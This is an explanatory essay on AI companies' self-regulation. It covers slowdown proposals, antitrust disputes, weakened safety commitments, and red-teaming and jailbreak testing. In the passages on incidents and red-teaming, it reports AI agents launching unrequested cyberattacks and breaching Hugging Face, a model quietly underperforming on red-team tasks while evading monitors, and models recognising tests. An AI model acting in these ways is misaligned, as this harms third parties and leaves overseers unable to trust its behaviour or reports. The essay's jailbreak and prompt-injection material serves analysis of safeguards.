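In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. Another was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

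In 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers, Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown. He now believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

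The evaluators could provide the confidence that an assurance game needs by checking that each company was keeping its promises. Amodei also thought the reward for racing ahead was smaller than people supposed. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wrote that countries would lose "relatively little strategic advantage" under a speed limit on self-improving AI. He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that restricted the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

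Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support that day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Agreeing on a speed was harder. ABC News noted that the companies were competing with one another and with China, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that President Trump opposed the idea. OpenAI had put off its own share sale for the year while it worked on safety.

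### The antitrust problem

Companies are free to slow down separately, but agreeing to do it together may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In effect, antitrust law is often meant to keep companies in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two shops that fear each other's discounts will both cut their prices. They would earn more if they agreed not to, but their customers would pay higher prices.

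Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work on safety. Both could be right, because they may have meant different things. Two companies can each let in outside evaluators without agreeing to offer their customers less, but an agreement to limit the pace of progress is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. An American waiver would also not cover Europe, where, Constantin noted, there was nobody to ask for one.

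Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The statements that Huamani quotes support the general idea of slowing down but don't specify a pace, so it may be difficult to prove an agreement.

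The subscribers believe that a competitive market leaves room for responsible behaviour, so they object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety, or ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But if Anthropic's view of competition is correct, companies that are allowed to slow down only separately will hardly slow down at all.

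Antitrust specialists disagreed about whether the companies needed special treatment. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argued that they had more room to work together on safety than the debate suggested, through several existing routes that differed in legal protection and oversight. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another way to organise safety talks until the US government took the lead.

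The Trump administration was also suspicious. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

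### Anthropic's small steps alone

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would slow down slightly on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wanted Congress to pass speed limits on AI that improves itself, which could supply the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The difference gives a rough idea of how much further Anthropic would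 go if its rivals had to do the same.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a company slowing down alone, because the delay was short and share prices move for many reasons.

Häggström thought the 14-day wait was hopelessly inadequate. He imagined six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain.

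## The view that promises without enforcement are empty

Anthropic chose to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, and it can drop the wait whenever it likes. Critics see the same weakness in nearly all of AI companies' safety promises. They expect a company to change a promise once keeping it becomes a burden.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, making it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He thinks Anthropic now has "only statements of intent", and that its staff should say they are "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them. He considers this part of a pattern. In 2022, Anthropic employees reassured people that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released some of the world's most capable models, and people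 were told that it had never promised not to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, said that companies which promise to do something safe and expensive later "renege as soon as the bill comes due".

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) criticizes OpenAI. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator, in a dispute over sharing information.

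Turner, Scorah and Koch also point to OpenAI's record of disclosure. In July, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Journalists later reported other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including at least one that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman said OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". This record is good evidence that outsiders cannot count on a company to report its own failures, but weaker evidence of a broken promise, because the incidents came before the accord.

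Others object to self-regulation as a whole. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that it is not enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several forms of AI governance on six dimensions and finds that AI companies' voluntary commitments fail on four and are strained on the other two, while the American system for approving AI in medical devices fails on none. The main complaint is that AI companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results, while the people affected have no practical way to challenge them.

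### Was the promise ever binding?

Anthropic (2023) introduced its first policy as "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time", wording that both sides of the later dispute can quote in their support.

The critics rely heavily on what employees said. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented there on Karnofsky's explanation of the new policy. He said Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP "binds them to a mast". Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then promise altogether. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though Habryka agreed that Karnofsky himself had never described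 the policy that way to him.

When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would actually pause, and that turned out to depend on whether its leaders still thought a pause was a good idea.

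Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gave a more candid answer, which Mowshowitz quotes. Thomas said no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was. He thought Anthropic and many of its staff had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the promises in 2023 and 2024 than now made sense, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own.

Thomas also said that early discussion of something like version 3 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The early talks were only discussions, and Anthropic's board did not approve the change until shortly before the company announced it. Still, employees could see for more than a year that the promise might be dropped, while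 the public could not.

The dispute matters because the promise was useful to Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, said the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment but rejected the last charge, saying the aim had been to make such promises easier to turn into law. Nobody could have enforced the promise in court, but some people chose their jobs and moderated their criticism partly because of it.

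### How Anthropic loosened its rules before 2026

Anthropic keeps a changelog at the end of the RSP with its reasons for most revisions. Three changes made before version 3.0 show how a company can loosen a rule while keeping its main promise.

The first was the wider exception in version 2.0, in October 2024, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

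The exception was defensible, but Anthropic did little to draw attention to it. The eleven notable changes described in the changelog for version 2.0 do not include it. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced" and said the company was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

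Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, so the old rule added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its explanation is reasonable, but reconsidering a list is a much vaguer duty than writing the next set of tests. Anthropic would also have had to keep the old promise within two months, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards.

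Anthropic gave two main reasons for excluding more insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 (May 2025). It thought the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also thought so few employees could steal a model that they didn't affect the risk much. The first reason is fairly strong, but the second is weaker because one employee who sold the weights or posted them online could give a great many people an unguarded model.

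Anthropic made both 2025 changes just before it had to meet the requirements they loosened. Critics say it did so because the burden of complying had become real. A more charitable explanation is that people find a rule's faults when they are about to apply it, because that is when they examine it most closely. The changelog is consistent with both explanations. If an outside body had needed to approve the changes, Anthropic would have had to persuade someone with less interest in the result.

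### What other companies changed

Anthropic gets much of the criticism partly because it publishes so much. The most recent study of how companies revise their frameworks, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), covers twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu matched 710 commitments between old and new versions and recorded whether each had become stronger or weaker. The table shows the totals for each company.

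| Company | Revisions compared | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Commitments strengthened | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

When companies meaningfully changed an existing commitment, they weakened it about 75% of the time. These figures do not show which company is safest, because a long, detailed policy has more commitments that can be weakened than a short, vague one. They also give a minor detail the same weight as a promise to pause, and the 75% excludes new commitments.

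Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the important changes, the account either did not mention the change or only hinted at it. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers could not identify 70% of the weakened commitments from these accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. These percentages exclude xAI, which published no account of its changes.

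For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially sped up research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", with no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version of its policy left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this change.

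The main weakness of Zhu's analysis is the coding. Claude models helped with the first round and carried out the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Different models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had properly announced the change. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that a company may simplify a public document while making its internal practice stricter. This is possible, but outsiders cannot tell when it has happened.

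### Do the promises have teeth?

An effective rule states a clear duty, is judged by someone outside the company, carries a penalty and is hard for the company to rewrite. Red teams, reporting channels and pause commitments all do badly on these criteria. The White House and Seoul commitments offer employees no rewards for reporting danger, so the table covers reporting channels but not rewards.

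| | Clear duty | Outside judge | Penalty | Hard to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red teams** | Partly: companies promise to test, but often leave open how hard and what follows | Seldom: the company usually interprets the results | None in the promise itself | No: version 2.0 of the RSP replaced tests fixed in advance with a broader argument for safety |
| **Reporting channels** | Fairly clear at Anthropic, which promises anonymous reports, a choice of recipients and protection from retaliation | No: Anthropic investigates the reports itself | None in the policy | No, except where the promise is also in an employee's contract |
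| **Pause commitments** | Clear in the first RSP, much narrower now | No: the company decides whether the conditions apply | None in the policy | No: Anthropic removed its main promise in 2026 |

The exception for contracts matters because Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Once a term like that is in a signed contract, the company owes it to a particular person and usually cannot change it alone. That makes it more like the telecommunications patent rule than anything else in the RSP is. Anthropic has also promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, although the reviewer will not judge whether its decisions were safe.

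California's law adds a penalty for companies that break their published frameworks, but it does little to stop them from rewriting the frameworks first. A company that makes an important change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to list each commitment it has weakened. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, which would take companies little work to produce and would make it much harder to weaken commitments unnoticed.

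OpenAI's rules look weak even if the company never rewrites them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow an action. The framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands tests for none. It allows the chief executive to release models with very dangerous abilities on his own authority, especially if other developers have already done so. It asks a board committee to hold him to account but does not guarantee that the committee will. This reading is harsh because it ignores what OpenAI normally does, but it is appropriate here because the purpose of an enforceable rule is to restrain a chief executive who wants to ignore it.

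### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, protecting model weights and offering bounties to outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, based on public evidence that it had done what it promised by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

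The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average for bounties and other outside reporting was 34%, and half the companies scored zero there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red teams had covered all the risks named in the commitments.

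A company could have kept its word and still scored low, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for work kept private, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some firms also have good reason to keep their security measures secret. But Wang and colleagues were sometimes generous, giving several companies full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures although they made no models that produced either. The study mainly shows that outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised, because the White House had set up no way to check.

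The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. This may be because industry groups help companies keep their promises, or equally because large, prominent companies have more staff to write reports and more reason to publish them.

### The chemical industry's experience

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties comes from the chemical industry. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American chemical trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that all its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

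Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work it requires.

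This comparison has a problem, since companies that choose to join may differ from those that don't. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. Their result was even worse for the programme, with members' plants producing about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants owned by other companies.

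But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, another 2013 study by the same two researchers, found that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may therefore need less outside pressure to keep promises that protect their own property and workers.

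If this applies to AI, voluntary rules should work best against dangers such as the theft of a company's models, and worst where people outside the company bear most of the harm. The nuclear industry's INPO did not have to rely as much on self-interest because a regulator backed it.

### Honest revisions and damaged reputations

Defenders reply that an honest revision is better than a promise nobody would keep, and even the critics largely agree. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought that pausing merely because of it would have looked like self-sabotage, though he still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable. The reply strongly supports Anthropic's decision to be open in February 2026, but it does little to defend self-regulation, because those who make it concede that the company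 would probably not have kept its promise when doing so became difficult.

Thomas offered a better version of the argument. Companies tried if-then promises voluntarily partly to find out whether they would work as law, and precise thresholds written years in advance turned out not to work very well. A failed experiment in company policy does less damage than a bad law. This is a good reason to let companies try out rules, provided they tell everyone it is a trial.

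The other main reply is that a company loses trust when it breaks its word. Karnofsky originally hoped RSPs could work without unbreakable promises, because he expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. Anthropic's work on its ASL-3 classifiers suggests that this can happen. Mowshowitz agrees that public anger was the enforcement mechanism, but complains that Karnofsky treated it as another reason to make fewer commitments.

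Damage to a company's reputation is a real but unreliable penalty. People can only punish changes they notice, and Zhu found that companies' own accounts do not identify most of the weakened commitments. The penalty also falls hardest on companies that make clear promises and admit to changing them. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay was distressed that people were criticising Anthropic more than OpenAI, which the reader thought took safety far less seriously. A company that wanted to protect its reputation could therefore promise less, or make its promises too vague for anyone to catch it breaking them.

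## Can a company's red team find the danger and stop the project?

Even a company that intends to keep its promises can act only on the dangers it knows about. Red teams try to find dangers before anyone outside the company does. They have become fairly good at finding ways to make a model help an attacker, but companies have given them little power to hold back a model when they find one.

### A red-team exercise from start to finish

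A red team begins by deciding what harm to look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposes questions to answer at this stage, such as which version of the model the team will attack, which safeguards it already has, and what counts as success.

Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5 show how specific the answers can be. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to vetted organisations, but stronger safeguards. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's filters should always block help with ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment. They should also block requests to write working attack code, even though security professionals do this legitimately, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who is asking. They block some low-risk requests as a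 precaution, and they should allow ordinary debugging. A tester has therefore found a serious failure if Fable 5 produces ransomware, but not if it helps with debugging.

Next the company gives the testers access, often more than a customer would have. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test others separately. The extra access makes up for a shortage of time, since testers may have only weeks, while criminals can keep trying for as long as a model is on sale.

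Human experts can look for weaknesses by hand, and AI systems can try huge numbers of variations on an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, spent searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of dangerous requests.

OpenAI also trained an AI attacker called GPT-Red. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) says that GPT-Red worked too well to release. It specializes in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user.

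Somebody then has to judge which attempts succeeded, since a model may appear to comply and still produce something useless. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. A looser rule would have counted more of the same answers as successes, so success rates from different red teams are often not comparable.

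The team should also report how serious each finding is. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to use, or is easier to discover.

The first of these factors can outweigh the rest. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. That score is sensible for a single old flaw, but the reasoning behind it has the usual weakness of arguments from marginal risk.

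The company then fixes what it can, for example by training a filter to recognise the attack. The testers retry the attack and variations on it, and check how many harmless requests the new filter blocks. A good team also keeps its old attacks and repeats them on later models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently did not do this well enough. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area FAR.AI tested.

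Finally, someone decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts to make a model fail, and none succeeds. If the model's true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make it less likely. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. But a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would still fail about 10,000 times in ten million uses.

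The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean attempts.

| Independent attempts, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts would be. SC Media reported that participants in a public bug bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. That is one attempt every 36 seconds, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. If each hour of work produced one new idea, the bounty tested 1,000 ideas, and the highest plausible chance that the next idea works is 0.3%, rather than the 0.003% that 100,000 independent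 attempts would imply. If the chance were 0.3%, attackers with another 1,000 ideas would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked.

A failure rate makes sense for accidents, which happen now and then across millions of ordinary conversations. But an attacker may need only one working jailbreak, because they can reuse it or post it online for others until the company notices.

Red-team attempts are also unlike ordinary use. OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations its models have handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To estimate ordinary behaviour, it took real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, write a new final reply to each. OpenAI predicted that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. This method helps predict everyday problems, but gives little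 indication of how long a skilled attacker would need to get help with a weapon.

A red team's results also depend on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's automated red team got Fable 5 to perform offensive cybersecurity tasks in 5.4% of attempts, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Anthropic told SC Media that most of the tasks were simple and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. So Fable 5 had no known failures when counting only universal jailbreaks and realistic attacks, but it did fail on some simple tasks.

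More worryingly, a model may behave well because it has detected the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

An AI tester may not try its hardest either. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that its monitors mostly missed this. If a company uses such a model to attack its next one, the attacker may find no flaws only because it held back. Human testers, or attackers built on a different company's model, would provide a check. The company could also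 plant known flaws in a system and see how many its AI testers report.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues wrote the best-known early criticism of AI red teaming. They examined six public exercises on early models, including GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The goals were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Organisers hoped this would encourage testers to try many things, but some testers with limited time kept returning to whatever was easiest, so dangers that took longer to expose could go untested. Organisers shared specific examples of bad behaviour in only three of the six cases.

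Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might do valuable red-teaming in private. But they thought presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer.

The charge is weaker now, at least for jailbreaks. Companies publish more results, and testers often look specifically for universal jailbreaks. There is also good evidence that attacks have become harder. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak but needed several hours after several model generations. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

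FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. The gap between companies suggests that the better safeguards are affordable and that some companies simply do less.

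But attacks also improve in response to better defences. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks of even the best-defended systems.

The criticism still applies to what red teams study. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers recommended imitating real attacks on whole products as well as testing the models inside them, and acknowledged healthy scepticism about how well red-teaming worked. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field has focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and that red-teaming should be an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits the problem. A team that spends all its time on jailbreaks can tell a company whether its filters work, but little about whether the company should train the model at all.

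### What outsiders found

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 show how much a company's own testers can miss. OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI later found new security vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI had already released.

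AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked. The model was already publicly available when these results appeared.

The next model did no better at first. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and dealt with the specific attacks AISI reported. FAR.AI later failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the repairs helped. Still, a few skilled people had found weaknesses in a system that OpenAI also put through an enormous amount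 of automated testing.

Fable 5 is the most revealing case because it was tested so extensively before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government, AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released both models on 9 June. An outsider soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

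Then researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, barring foreigners from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the flaw was minor because many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. The company still built a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

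Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that the Amazon method gave attackers little they did not already have, but it does not explain why so much testing missed the method. Techzine reported that the method was surprisingly simple, citing Katie Moussouris, a founder of bug bounty programmes who said she was the only outside expert to have read the report. The most likely explanation is that red teams tend to find what they look for, and the earlier testers were looking mainly for universal jailbreaks, which matter more than narrow ones.

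0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, said it already had eleven working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the Amazon report made headlines. 0DIN has an obvious interest in making such discoveries sound important, and all eleven could be minor. Even so, people outside a company may know of flaws that its own red team does not.

### Bug bounties and in-house teams

Bug bounties attract testers with many backgrounds, who may think of things that employees would not, and the company pays only for useful reports. In-house testers, however, can see how the safeguards work and start testing before the model is finished. They can also examine unreleased models that the company would not want strangers to handle.

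The public bounty for Fable 5 found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a particular task. After the suspension, Anthropic opened another programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. It also began setting up a team to watch for important reports 24 hours a day.

Anthropic wants an in-house team that finds more flaws than all its bounty hunters combined. This is a worthwhile goal because employees can work on a model long before the public sees it. But it is a flawed measure of progress, because Anthropic could also reach it by letting its bounties become less attractive. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same model for the same period, keep the prizes high, and count serious jailbreaks separately from trivial ones. Even if the in-house team found more flaws, Anthropic should keep the bounties, since outsiders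 may catch some that the team misses.

OpenAI's bounties show how much depends on what the company agrees to pay for. In April 2026, a month after opening a general bounty for safety problems, it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) set out the conditions. A single prompt had to get answers to all five of OpenAI's test questions, in a new conversation and without alerting the company's moderation system. Only the first person to succeed would get the full prize, but partial successes could earn less. Researchers had to apply and had about three months to test.

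The challenge covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A jailbreak that worked only on the ChatGPT website would not have qualified, even though someone trying to make a weapon could use it. Narrow rules make entries easier to compare, but the company learns less about its other products.

The prize was also modest for the work involved. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is a rough guide to the cost, although it applies to later models and different tests. A researcher who spent that much would need at least a 56% chance of winning $25,000 to break even, and someone else might win it first. Many people will do such work out of curiosity or for their reputation, but a company that relies on those motives cannot conclude much from an unclaimed prize.

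OpenAI pays far more for ordinary security flaws. In November 2026 it raised its rewards, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT could earn a basic reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a high-quality report and for regular contributors. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that the company also planned a security sprint in which outside researchers would use AI to look for flaws.

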